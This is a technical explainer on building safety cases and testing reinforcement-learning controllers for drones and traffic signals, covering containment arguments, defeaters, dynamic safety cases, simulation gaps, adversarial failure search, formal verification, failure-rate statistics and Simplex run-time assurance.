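SR2 could refer to a single long stay in unsafe zones or to the total time spent there over a mission. The hazard analysis behind it concerned the total, and found substantial risk to the cargo at around 20 steps or more. An average across missions cannot show whether each mission stays below that level. If half the missions spent no time in the zones and the other half spent 32 steps there, the average would be 16, but half the missions would exceed that level. A testable version would be "in at least 99% of missions, the total time in unsafe zones is under 20 steps."

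### Arguing about what surrounds the policy

AMLAS-RL deals mostly with how developers make and test the policy. Other methods pay more attention to the equipment and people around it.

The lightest approach is SAFE-RL, a questionnaire from the University of Notre Dame. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) divides safety into readiness for the real world, risk management and human control, and lists 17 questions under these goals. Each answer needs evidence or a written justification. Three reinforcement learning engineers, two of them co-authors, answered the questions for projects involving small drones or ground vehicles.

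One question is whether the system can detect situations unlike its training. The first engineer described a measure of how far new observations lie from the training data, with alarms at set thresholds. The second admitted having no complete answer and assumed the drone would have some anomaly detection. SAFE-RL is useful for exposing such gaps early, but an answer describing planned features cannot serve as evidence in a finished case. The questionnaire also fits unattended systems poorly. When asked what the human overseer would see, the third engineer answered "N/A", because nobody oversees that system after deployment. For an unattended drone, that answer should prompt a search for whatever replaces the overseer.

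Adelard's templates are more detailed. One covers a learned component with a safety monitor. Its top claim rests on the component, *guards* that detect trouble, and recovery actions. An environment guard detects conditions the component cannot handle, such as bad light. A health guard looks for signs that the component itself is unreliable, such as tiny changes in its input altering its output. A behaviour guard checks inputs and outputs against fixed bounds. Bloomfield and colleagues use no machine learning in the guards or recovery actions in their example, so that engineers can verify those parts by conventional means.

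The difficult part is supporting the side claim that these pieces work together. Bloomfield and colleagues held workshops to collect defeaters, or reasons the claim might be false. A guard may react too slowly, or interrupt so often that it creates danger elsewhere. The component and its guard may also depend on the same faulty satellite signal. Independence matters because if five sensors are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 99% of the time, but if rain blinds all five at once, the extra four add nothing.

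The template's worked example is a camera that recognizes objects, so a team would have to adapt the template for a learned controller. The team would also have to show that there is a region where the machine is both safe and useful, and that this region is easier to describe and verify than the controller's policy.

Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, do work through the case of a learned controller. They put a neural network behind a safety filter, a component that changes an unsafe command as little as possible to make it safe, and argue that the combination can meet the US military's airworthiness criteria. Let $P$ be the safety property, such as staying inside a geofence. The usual argument and theirs have these forms:

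$$C \wedge V \;\therefore\; P \qquad\qquad C' \wedge R \wedge V' \;\therefore\; P$$

On the left, engineers verify properties of the controller ($C$) and the vehicle ($V$) and conclude that $P$ holds. Verifying $C$ is impractical for a large neural network. On the right, they verify the filter ($R$) and need only simpler properties of the controller and vehicle ($C'$ and $V'$).

The argument for the filter works by induction. Suppose the aircraft is in a safe state from which at least one safe command exists. If the filter passes only commands that lead to another such state, the aircraft is safe at the next step, and therefore at every later step as long as the filter stays in control. Engineers must show that they derived the filter's constraints correctly, that the constraints can all be satisfied at once, and that the computer can solve them in time.

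This approach requires a long list of evidence. Rowanhill and colleagues count 51 items, though their table adds up to 55. The largest group is proofs and mathematical analysis, and much of the rest comes from checking models and simulations.

The paper examines parts of the standard and finds two criteria that a neural network could not practically meet by the usual methods. One concerns software that contributes to hazards. For this criterion, the argument covers only the hazards that the filter's constraints prevent, so a filter that enforces a geofence does not protect against a flat battery. The paper describes an abstract design and lists the evidence that anyone with a real aircraft would still have to collect.

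### One drone, two arguments

Whether the safety case relies on the policy or on what contains it makes a large practical difference. Suppose the example drone may leave its geofence on at most one flight in 10,000. If the argument relies on the policy, it depends on the policy being good enough to meet that limit.

| Claim | Evidence needed | If the policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator reproduces the drone's flight throughout the operating domain | Comparison with real flights, including gusts and worn batteries | Stands |
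| In simulation, the policy leaves the geofence on no more than one flight in 10,000 | About 30,000 flights without an exit, plus tests that start near the boundary | Fails |
| The policy flies the real drone as it flies the simulated one | Flight trials of the released version | Fails |
| The drone flies only within its operating domain | Measurements of wind, battery condition and satellite reception | Stands |

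The second version relies on containing a bad policy. A monitor watches the drone and hands control to a simple fallback controller before the drone gets too close to the boundary. The drone lands after any takeover, so each flight has at most one.

| Claim | Evidence needed | If the policy changes |
|---|---|---|
| The policy cannot bypass the monitor | Inspection of software and wiring; attempts to send commands around the monitor | Stands if only the policy's parameters change |
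| Whatever misleads the policy does not also mislead the monitor | Separate position sensors; analysis of shared faults | Stands if the inputs stay the same |
| When needed, the monitor and fallback fail to keep the drone inside no more than once in 1,000 times | Braking calculations; about 3,000 successful takeovers from the hardest states any policy could reach | Stands |
| The policy needs a takeover on no more than one flight in ten | 29 representative flights without a takeover | Fails |
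| The drone flies only within its operating domain | As in the first version | Stands |

Multiplying one in ten by one in 1,000 gives the required one in 10,000. The flight counts give 95% confidence if no failures occur, assuming the flights are independent and typical of service.

The last claim about the policy matters even in a monitored system, because no fallback works every time and a worse policy uses it more often. The claim is easy to overlook because people often describe monitored systems as safe whatever the policy does. If a retrained policy needed a takeover on every flight, the drone would leave the geofence on up to one flight in 1,000, ten times the limit, even though the monitor and fallback were no less reliable than before.

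A change to the policy therefore breaks both arguments. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a strict rule under which an unresolved doubt about a claim leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the top-level claim. By that rule, neither drone should fly unattended until the team has repaired the case. The second version takes much less work to repair, because the team repeats 29 flights instead of 30,000 simulated flights and a set of flight trials.

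If the policy changes during flight, there is no time to test the new version on even 29 flights. The designers could then drop the claim about the policy and assume that every flight needs a takeover. The monitor and fallback must then fail no more than once in 10,000 flights, which takes about ten times as much testing to support.

Tests of the containment should include deliberately bad policies. Collins Aerospace's slide deck *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a test in which engineers trained a component only on morning data and ran it at 4 pm to provoke unsafe behaviour. The monitor intervened and kept the system safe. The test covered only one bad component, but a well-trained policy would hardly have tested the monitor at all.

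The second argument covers only the geofence. Collisions with aircraft and falls onto people need separate arguments. For any hazard that no monitor can detect in time, the team has to rely on the quality of the policy.

### The authors want the answer to be yes

People who write safety cases usually work for, or are paid by, somebody who wants the system in service. Nancy Leveson, the developer of STPA, has long argued that the format encourages confirmation bias, leading writers to look for evidence that the system is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. According to Hawkins, Leveson and others also complain that teams write the case after the design is finished, when it can no longer improve anything, and treat it as paperwork.

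Both sides cite the loss of the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 in Afghanistan in 2006. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the main dangers. According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry*, he named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Hawkins points out that Haddon-Cave also believed a properly prepared case would have saved the aircraft.

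Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, reject the complaint that teams always write them at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research that found it extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

The most convincing reply is independent challenge. In Imrie and colleagues' example, the developers' random trials showed no problem, but a separate team with a hidden test plan found one by starting the vehicle near the obstacle. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous safety cases, warns that outside reviewers tend to be involved only occasionally and late. Hawkins's answer is to have the people writing the argument look for challenges after each level before adding the next, and to hold independent reviews as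 well.

Writing defeaters into the case gives reviewers something specific to challenge. One defeater for the drone's containment argument is that wind could lengthen its stopping distance. At 15 m/s, the drone needs 45 m to stop, including the distance it travels before braking. But if 15 m/s is its airspeed, a permitted 5 m/s tailwind can raise its ground speed to 20 m/s, and it then needs about 77 m. A monitor that triggers 45 m from the boundary would let the drone cross it. The team can resolve the defeater by capping ground speed at 15 m/s or by triggering the monitor farther from the boundary.

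*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that an unsystematic search for defeaters also suffers from confirmation bias and depends on who does it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, add that poor records let people game an audit and project false confidence. They propose a standard card for each defeater that records who raised the doubt and how, which part of the system it affects, what the team did about it, and what risk remains. The cards also preserve rejected objections, which a later reviewer may judge differently. They have tried the cards on two case studies but have not yet tested them with users.

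Other researchers try to measure confidence directly. The simplest score, described in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), gives the number of resolved defeaters alongside the total, so a case with nine of ten resolved scores 9|10. However, the unresolved defeater could be the one about the tailwind, and a team can improve its score by listing easy doubts. More elaborate methods calculate probabilities. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study, found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results when practitioners used them. Their proponents usually gave one example with a plausible answer and did no controlled experiment. Such numbers may help a team find weak points in its argument, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether to let a drone fly.

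### Updating the case from service data

Even an honest safety case can go out of date. Batteries wear, a new tower block changes the wind, and drivers find a new short cut through the example intersection. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) notes that, for drones, assumptions that held at design time may stop holding in operation.

A *dynamic safety case* links claims to data from service, so that the case changes as the data comes in. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed the idea in 2015. The link is usually a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold attached to a particular claim. For the example drone, an obvious indicator is the share of flights that need a takeover. If it rises above one in ten, the claim about the policy is false and can no longer support the one-in-10,000 limit. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) states that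 a vehicle in service should never have an invalid argument, so a sensible team would set a warning level well below one in ten and investigate when the share reaches it.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, automate the update. They split the weight on each claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After $r$ good observations and $s$ violations, the values are

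$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

Their example is a car's traffic-cone detector. In design-time tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and almost no uncertainty. They then add some uncertainty by hand, since the test data may not represent real road conditions.

During operation, the software checks ten video frames at a time and counts a violation whenever the detector misses at least half the nearby cones in a frame. Ten frames without a violation give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. With three violations, belief falls to 0.58 and disbelief rises to 0.25. The software combines this result with the existing values for the claim, then shifts some belief to disbelief in proportion to the violations. Confidence therefore drops immediately after a violation and recovers slowly, which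 deliberately departs from standard probability theory.

The demonstration ran in a simulator, where the software had the position of every cone. A real car would not have this information, so it would need another way to detect its errors. The method also treats successive groups of frames as independent, although a cone hidden in one group is likely to be hidden in the next. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that choosing the thresholds may take extensive tuning.

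A policy that keeps learning is harder to assure because its past record comes from earlier versions. If the drone has flown 1,000 flights without a takeover and then updates its policy, the count has to start again, because the new policy did not fly those flights. The evidence about braking and the monitor can carry over.

*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) sketches a safety argument for a reinforcement learning system. At every moment, the system must be in a safe configuration, changing safely to another one, moving safely into a fail-safe state, or already in that state. The paper leaves all four claims undeveloped. For a learning drone, the second is the hardest to support, because each update must be shown to add no new hazard before it takes effect. Bragg and Habli also raise the possibility that the system could write its own safety argument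 as it learns, which they call "highly contentious". Such an argument would lack independence because the system would be judging its own policy.

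## Testing the policy before it is released

Test results must support the safety case's claims about the policy. Test teams usually start with cheap tests that endanger nobody, then move on to expensive ones that could put people at risk. If the policy fails seriously at any stage, the team retrains it.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation across the operating domain | Average performance, and gross weaknesses under each declared condition | Effects the simulator leaves out |
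| Deliberate search for failures | That a particular failure exists | That none remain, or how often failures occur |
| Formal verification | That a property holds for every input or state in a stated set | That the mathematical model matches the machine |
| Hardware in the loop | That the policy runs in time on the real equipment | How real traffic or air responds |
| Shadow operation | What the policy decides on live data | What those decisions would have led to |
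| Limited field trial | How the whole system behaves in ordinary service | Rare failures |

### Simulation across the operating domain

Simulation is the only practical way to cover a whole operating domain. Suppose the example drone's team divides its domain into five wind speeds, eight wind directions, four battery levels, and three levels each of flying speed, visibility and satellite reception. That makes 4,320 combinations. If the policy completes 29 flights under one combination without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one flight in ten under those conditions. Testing every combination this way takes about 125,000 flights.

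Computing power is hardly an obstacle to testing a drone policy in simulation. *Crazyflow* (Schuck, Rath and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone simulator that reaches about 900 million steps per second on a consumer graphics card. At that rate, and with 500 steps per simulated second, 125,000 ten-minute flights would take less than a minute. Choosing the right test conditions and simulating the physics accurately are harder.

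Kwesiga and colleagues compared a narrowly and a broadly trained signal policy, and their results show how much the choice of conditions matters. They trained the first policy on demand pattern A alone and the second on patterns A, B and C, and kept patterns D, E and F for testing. They re-optimized the actuated controller for each test pattern, which made it a strong baseline. Every controller ran for 10 simulated two-hour periods, and the results exclude the first 15 minutes of each.

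On pattern A, both policies beat actuated control on every movement. Delay for through traffic fell by 11–14% on the main street and by 28–32% on the side street. Pattern D differed most from A, scoring 0.60 on an index where 0 means identical. On D, the policy trained only on A caused longer delays than actuated control for eastbound left-turn and through traffic. The policy trained on three patterns beat actuated control on most movements but did slightly worse on the two side-street left turns, which carried only 60 vehicles an hour each and so counted for little in its reward.

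The broader policy's success on D is less impressive because pattern D, though 0.60 away from A, is only 0.35 away from B, which that policy had trained on. The tests also kept demand between half of the intersection's capacity and slightly above full capacity, which leaves out quiet nights and severe congestion. The study measured delay, so it provides no direct evidence about safety.

### Measuring the gap between simulator and world

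The usual way to measure the gap is to run the same policy in both places under the same conditions and subtract. For a quantity $m$ such as average travel time,

$$\Delta = m_{\text{real}} - m_{\text{sim}},$$

and a positive $\Delta$ means that the policy does worse in the real world.

*Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) divides the gap between simulation and reality for traffic signals into four parts. An observation gap arises when detectors miscount or cover only the last few metres of a lane. An action gap arises when the equipment delays or rejects a command. A transition gap arises when drivers behave differently from simulated ones, for instance in snow. A reward gap arises when the city wants something that the training reward left out. The researchers created each gap separately in 10 road networks modelled on five real places, and tested 18 methods of reducing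 the damage.

All four gaps worsened performance, and delayed commands did the most harm. The policies made a decision every 10 s, but each command took effect 20–60 s later. Methods that predicted the traffic at the moment a command would take effect recovered most of the loss, while simply training with the delay recovered little. No method for the observation, transition or reward gap worked everywhere. When detectors failed, even the best remedy tended to make travel times longer than they were with no remedy.

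A team therefore can't assume that general robustness training has closed the gap. It has to find out which gaps exist at its own intersection. *Sim2Signal* can't show this, because its "real world" is a second simulator. The paper ranks only the gaps that the researchers chose to create, and it doesn't include pedestrians.

For drones, researchers can measure the gap directly. They fly the same path in the simulator and in reality, then calculate the root-mean-square distance between the two tracks:

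$$e = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \left\lVert p_k^{\text{sim}} - p_k^{\text{real}} \right\rVert^2},$$

where $p_k$ is the drone's position at moment $k$. Schuck and colleagues did this with the Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, flying in circles. At 9 s per lap, their simulator was off by 18 mm and three others by 47–104 mm. At 3.5 s per lap, theirs was off by 60 mm and two of the others by 122 and 226 mm. In the remaining simulator the drone crashed too often to give a result, although the real one flew the circle.

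Flying about 2.6 times as fast more than tripled the best simulator's error. A gap between simulation and real flight measured on the example drone at 5 m/s would be a poor guide to its behaviour at 15 m/s. The comparison also used a conventional controller, and a learned policy may show a larger gap because training rewards it for exploiting the simulator's errors.

A simulator that matches reality on one quantity may not match it on others. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares a simulated and a real car in a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round to face the other way. Both cars made the same rotation, but the simulator gave peak sideways accelerations 3.5–11 times the real ones and only about a tenth of the real body roll. Anyone using it to judge the risk of a rollover would have greatly underestimated that risk. *The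 Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, accordingly compares simulation with reality separately for scenes, sensing and control.

Simulators leave out some effects altogether. *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (2026) tested guidance software for an uncrewed aircraft and lists gusts, stalls, and sensor and actuator delays among the effects its simulations did not properly cover. Gusts and delays affect whether the example drone can stop before its geofence.

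Running the policy in a second simulator is a partial check that takes little effort. *E2E-Fly* (2026) moves a drone policy from its training simulator to a different one before any real flight. This can expose behaviour that depends on one simulator's quirks, but not problems caused by something both simulators leave out.

### Searching for failures on purpose

Random tests rarely produce the conditions in which a good policy fails. In *Safety testing and enhancement of urban traffic signals for safe deployment*, Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train an adversary to find these conditions. The adversary chooses traffic demand that makes a signal controller unsafe. It treats the controller as a black box, so the method works on any signal controller.

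A dangerous demand pattern matters more if it happens often. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine the estimated severity of crashes with the likelihood of the demand that leads to them, using more than 11 years of real traffic counts. In its simplest form, such a measure is

$$\text{risk} = \sum_{d} P(d)\, S(d),$$

where $P(d)$ is the share of hours with demand pattern $d$ and $S(d)$ is the severity of what happens then. A pattern with severity 10 that occurs in one hour in 10,000 adds 0.001. A pattern with severity 1 that occurs in one hour in 100 adds 0.01, so it deserves attention first.

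The researchers then added the failures they had found to the training conditions and retrained the weak controllers. Risk fell consistently, with a slight to modest loss of efficiency. This is a good use of the failures, but they no longer test the retrained policy well, because passing cases it was trained on is weak evidence that it is safe. Testing it properly requires a new search for failures.

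Such searches have to stay realistic. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) says the central challenge is to balance exposing failures with keeping scenarios plausible. An adversary could probably crash the example drone every time with a 30 m/s gust, but the drone's operating domain only allows winds up to 5 m/s.

Adaptive stress testing uses a reinforcement learning tester to search for the most likely route to a failure. In *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022) warn that this method misses sparse failures and tends to find ones similar to those it has already found. They propose searching widely in a crude, fast simulator and using the results to guide a search in a detailed one. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving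 Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) instead train a generative model to produce varied failures of an automated car at a four-way intersection.

Because the tester picks hard cases on purpose, the number of failures found does not measure how often the policy would fail in normal use. If a search for failures finds none, the policy may be safe or the search may have been poor.

### Do simulated collisions predict real ones?

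Drivers in traffic simulators normally avoid each other, so to produce collisions for SafeLight, Du and colleagues made drivers more likely to ignore vehicles already in the intersection. They preferred this to real crash data because it gave them a much larger sample. In one comparison, averaged over 10 runs, a plain reinforcement learning (RL) controller had 24.5 collisions and fixed timings had 7.0. Adding a penalty to the RL controller for breaking left-turn safety rules reduced collisions to zero. Average delay was then 16.6 s, compared with 10.7 s under plain RL and 27.4 s under fixed timings.

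Another version of SafeLight replaced unsafe actions directly. Du and colleagues expected it to prevent every collision, but a few still happened. Replays showed that these involved the yellow light. In one, a driver turned left on green while an oncoming driver came through on yellow. In another, a car that had entered on yellow was still in the intersection when its light turned red. This finding is more useful than the number of collisions because engineers can tell from it that they should look at the clearance intervals.

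After each simulated collision, *CFLight* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewinds to the moment before it, predicts what would have followed from other signal choices, and adds the predictions to the training data. The paper reports up to 93.1% fewer collisions than plain RL. The table gives its results for an invented intersection and for one modelled on a real junction in Cologne. Two versions of the method, CFLight-Loss and CFLight-R, use this information through the training loss and the reward respectively.

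| Controller | Collisions (invented) | Average delay (invented) | Vehicles served (invented) | Collisions (Cologne) | Average delay (Cologne) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RL | 19 | 4.2 s | 1,786 | 40.1 | 5.5 s |
| Fixed timings | 7.6 | 31.2 s | 1,782 | 35.1 | 67.3 s |
| CFLight-Loss | 1.3 | 29.9 s | 1,107 | 13.3 | 47.7 s |
| CFLight-R | 2.5 | 8.7 s | 1,803 | 5.3 | 20.3 s |

The 93.1% improvement came from CFLight-Loss at the invented intersection, where it served 38% fewer vehicles than plain RL and made them wait seven times as long. Some of the improvement may come from having fewer cars in the intersection. CFLight-R seems to offer the better tradeoff. It had 87% fewer collisions than plain RL at both intersections, though delay doubled at one and nearly quadrupled at the other.

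These counts cannot be used to forecast real crashes. Nineteen collisions among 1,786 vehicles is about one for every 94, a rate no city would tolerate, and it depends on how reckless the researchers made the drivers. Comparisons between controllers are more believable if the ranking stays the same when the drivers and street layout change. Even that is uncertain, because plain RL had 2.5 times as many collisions as fixed timings at the invented intersection but only 14% more in Cologne, where the spreads of the two results overlap.

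Real crashes are too rare to show quickly whether a controller is safe. Suppose an intersection averages four crashes a year and has two in its first year under a new controller. Even if the controller had no effect, chance would produce two or fewer crashes in about 24% of years. Road engineers therefore also count near misses, using measures such as time to collision, the distance between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. The National Academies' *Estimating Effectiveness of Safety Treatments in the Absence of Crash Data* (2023) demonstrates such measures on two road-safety treatments.

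The National Academies' *Crash Modification Factors for Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026) relates routine performance reports from signal equipment to crash records, with separate results for injury crashes and for crashes between left-turning and oncoming vehicles. A team could compute the same reports from simulated traffic and use this relationship to estimate crashes. However, the relationship comes from comparing different intersections, and it may not hold for a policy that orders green lights in a way none of those intersections did.

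### What formal verification can prove

A test covers one case at a time, whereas formal verification proves a statement about every case in a set. The simplest proofs about neural networks bound the output over a range of inputs. Take a network with a single neuron that computes a braking command $a$ from the drone's speed $v$ and its distance $d$ from the geofence:

$$a = 1.5 \times \max(0,\; 0.5v - 0.1d).$$

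For speeds of 14–15 m/s and distances of 40–50 m, the term $0.5v - 0.1d$ is at least $7 - 5 = 2$ and at most $7.5 - 4 = 3.5$. The command therefore lies between 3 and 5.25 m/s². This proves that the network commands at least 3 m/s², the example drone's full braking, for all of the infinitely many combinations of speed and distance in these ranges.

In a larger network, the verifier carries such ranges from layer to layer, and they become too wide. If two neurons both equal the speed and the network subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −1 to 1. More exact methods split the problem into cases according to which neurons are active. A network of 300 neurons has up to $2^{300}$ such cases, or about $10^{90}$, so the verifier must rule out most of them in bulk. In 2017, researchers did this for networks of that size designed for an aircraft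 collision-avoidance system. RAPTOR's network is small, but its internal memory makes each command depend on the flight so far, so bounding a single step is not enough.

Proving that the drone stays inside its geofence requires closed-loop reachability analysis, not just a bound on the policy's commands. The verifier starts with a set of possible states and bounds the policy's commands over that set. It then applies a model of the physics, including every gust the model allows, to get the set of possible next states, and repeats. If none of the sets touches the boundary, the drone cannot cross it within the period covered, as long as the model is right.

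The sets tend to grow. Suppose the drone's position is uncertain by 1 m, its speed by 0.5 m/s, and its acceleration, because of wind, by 0.5 m/s². If the calculation gives the policy no credit for correcting errors, the uncertainty in position after $t$ seconds is

$$1 + 0.5t + 0.25t^2 \text{ metres}.$$

That is 11 m after 5.5 s, the time the example drone needs to stop, and 111 m after 20 s. By then the verifier may report that a breach is possible when it is not.

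In 2022, Baheri and colleagues gave 5–20 s as the typical horizon. Their own trajectory predictions assumed either a constant command or no command, and they left the network's reactions to future work. An analysis over that horizon could show that the drone can brake in time from a given state, but it wouldn't cover a 300 s flight home. They also thought that aviation decision systems face too wide a range of situations for formal methods to cover in full.

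At the intersection, the fixed logic around the policy is much easier to verify than the policy itself. It has a limited number of phases and timers, so a model checker (software that explores every state a system can reach) can prove that no sequence of requests produces conflicting greens or cuts short a pedestrian clearance. The proof holds whatever the policy requests, so it makes sense to start formal proof here.

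### Real equipment, live data and a first trial

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the policy works with the equipment it will use in service while a simulator supplies the flight or the traffic. For the example drone, the test would show whether the flight computer keeps to its share of the 0.5 s delay. An extra 0.1 s of delay adds 1.5 m to the stopping distance at 15 m/s. The State of Oregon's *HILS Instruction Manual* also supports using real signal controllers because ordinary simulators may lack their more advanced functions.

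Zhang, Zachár and colleagues (2026) write that existing signal test rigs support only pre-programmed timing plans, which would rule out testing a policy that chooses each green in real time. They present a rig that allows such control. Their description of earlier rigs may be too sweeping, because MnDOT's *Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* (2024) had already described one in which a new algorithm, based on upstream and downstream vehicle counts, ran the signal display through a commercial controller. Researchers had tested that algorithm extensively in simulation, but according to MnDOT nobody had yet tried it on real signals in the US.

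Some tests also use live sensors. In *MDRC*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) connected four roadside radars at a real intersection to a signal-control algorithm and a commercial controller, and ran the system for 9.16 hours. The algorithm never recommended anything outside the signal plan, but no decision was available in 69 of about 32,400 control cycles, or on average once every eight minutes. Equipment like this needs a default for missing decisions, and simulation alone might never have shown how often it would need one.

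In shadow operation, the policy receives live data and the team records what it would have done while the existing controller runs the intersection. This exposes the policy to real detectors and their faults at no risk. But the traffic responds only to the existing controller. Suppose the policy's choice would differ from the controller's at one decision in ten, independently each time. With one decision every 5 s, the chance that their choices match for a whole minute is $0.9^{12}$, or 28%. Once they differ, the queues are no longer the ones the policy would have produced. Shadow results are therefore good evidence about single decisions but weak evidence about sequences of them.

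A limited field trial gives the policy real control under restrictions. The drone might fly over empty land with a pilot ready to take over, and the signal policy might run in quiet hours with an engineer at the cabinet. Only a trial like this tests everything together. It should expose common problems quickly, but it may miss rare ones, since a full month at one intersection is only 720 hours.

### How many hours without a failure

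Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour and the hours are independent. The probability of $n$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of $\lambda$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A 720-hour trial without a failure supports a claim of fewer than one failure per 240 hours. The *MDRC* test produced no out-of-plan recommendations, which supports a claim that they occur less than once about every three hours.

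To show that a policy fails less than once per million hours, a team needs about 3 million failure-free hours. A fleet of 100 drones flying 8 hours a day logs 292,000 hours a year, so it would need a little over ten years. A single failure in that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or 16 years, and a policy update may require the team to start counting again.

The amount of testing needed depends on what counts as a failure. The JARUS ground-risk target is fewer than one death per million flight hours, and most crashes kill nobody. If one crash in ten were fatal, the operator could allow one crash per 100,000 hours, a rate the fleet could demonstrate in about a year. The operator would also need evidence that no more than one crash in ten is fatal.

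Traffic signals accumulate operating hours faster than drones because they run all day. About 340 intersections using the same policy would log 3 million hours in a year. But those hours are not independent if one snowstorm covers all 340 intersections, and many are quiet night hours when almost any controller would be safe.

### Making do with fewer hours

*Rare-event simulation.* Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. If $p(x)$ is the real probability of condition $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulator, the estimated failure rate over $N$ simulated flights is

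$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)},$$

where $F$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the drone is in danger only in strong gusts, which occur on one flight in 10,000. The team simulates 1,000 flights, all with such a gust, and the drone leaves its geofence on 20 of them. The estimate is $0.02 \times 0.0001$, or two failures per million flights. Ordinary simulation would need about 500,000 flights to produce a single failure.

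This saves a great deal of computing but does not make the simulator more accurate. If strong gusts are three times as common in reality as in the simulator, the failure rate is also three times as high. The estimate also leaves out any failure that happens without a gust.

A Bayesian calculation combines the fleet's flight hours with evidence engineers already have from design analysis and similar drones. If that evidence is equivalent to $n_0$ failure-free hours and the fleet flies $n$ hours without a failure, one simple version of the calculation gives an upper bound on the failure rate of $3/(n_0+n)$ per hour. With $n_0$ at 2 million, the fleet needs only one million failure-free hours, or about three and a half years, to reach a bound of one failure per million hours. But the 2 million is a judgement, and it is hard to defend for a new learned policy because experience with other policies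 may not apply to it.

*Moving the claim to the fallback.* The most promising reply is to rely on containment, as in the second version of the drone's safety case. If the policy needs a takeover at most once per 100 hours, and the monitor and fallback fail on at most one takeover in 10,000, the whole system fails at most once per million hours. Demonstrating the first rate takes 300 hours without a takeover. The fleet logs that many in less than half a day, though the team would want to spread them over varied weather. Demonstrating the second takes 30,000 successful takeovers, which the team can stage. At two minutes each, they take 1,000 hours.

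The total is about 1,300 hours instead of 3 million, with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold. This assumes that the staged takeovers are as hard as those in service, where the policy may hand over a drone that is moving fast, tilted and close to the boundary.

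## Fallback controllers for drones

Staged takeovers can replace millions of flight hours only if the fallback controller can recover the drone from whatever state it is in at takeover. That depends on when the fallback takes over and which parts of the drone still work. In this arrangement, called run-time assurance, a trusted monitor checks an untrusted controller while the machine is running and overrides it before it does harm.

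The untrusted controller can be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS uses the jet's predicted path and a terrain map and needs no model of the pilot, so the same logic would work with a neural network at the controls.

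### The Simplex architecture

Much of run-time assurance builds on Simplex, a 1990s design for upgrading control software on a running machine. Lui Sha made the general case for it in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarizes the idea as combining the safety of a simple controller with the features of a complex one. The Boeing 777 similarly backs up its sophisticated normal controller with a simpler one.

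On the example drone, Simplex would have four parts:

- **The untrusted controller** is the learned policy, which flies the patrol.
- **The fallback controller** brakes at 3 m/s² until the drone is stationary, then carries out a last resort such as flying home.
- **The monitor** tracks position, speed and battery charge.
- **The switching rule** determines which controller's commands reach the rotors.

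Engineers can verify the last three by conventional means because none of them has to patrol well. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still uses Simplex as the basis for protecting learned systems in operation, because engineers cannot yet completely verify realistic ones.

Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance also adds cost, more parts that can fail and more ways for an attacker to get in. They advise against using run-time assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job. If the drone's fallback controller could fly an acceptable patrol by itself, the operator would do better to leave out the learned policy.

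### The recoverable set

Letting the policy fly until it is about to break a limit is unsafe, because inertia can carry the drone past the limit after the fallback controller takes over. If a drone is flying straight at its geofence at 15 m/s and the fallback takes over 20 m inside the boundary, the drone covers 7.5 m before the brakes take effect, crosses the boundary at about 12 m/s and stops 25 m outside.

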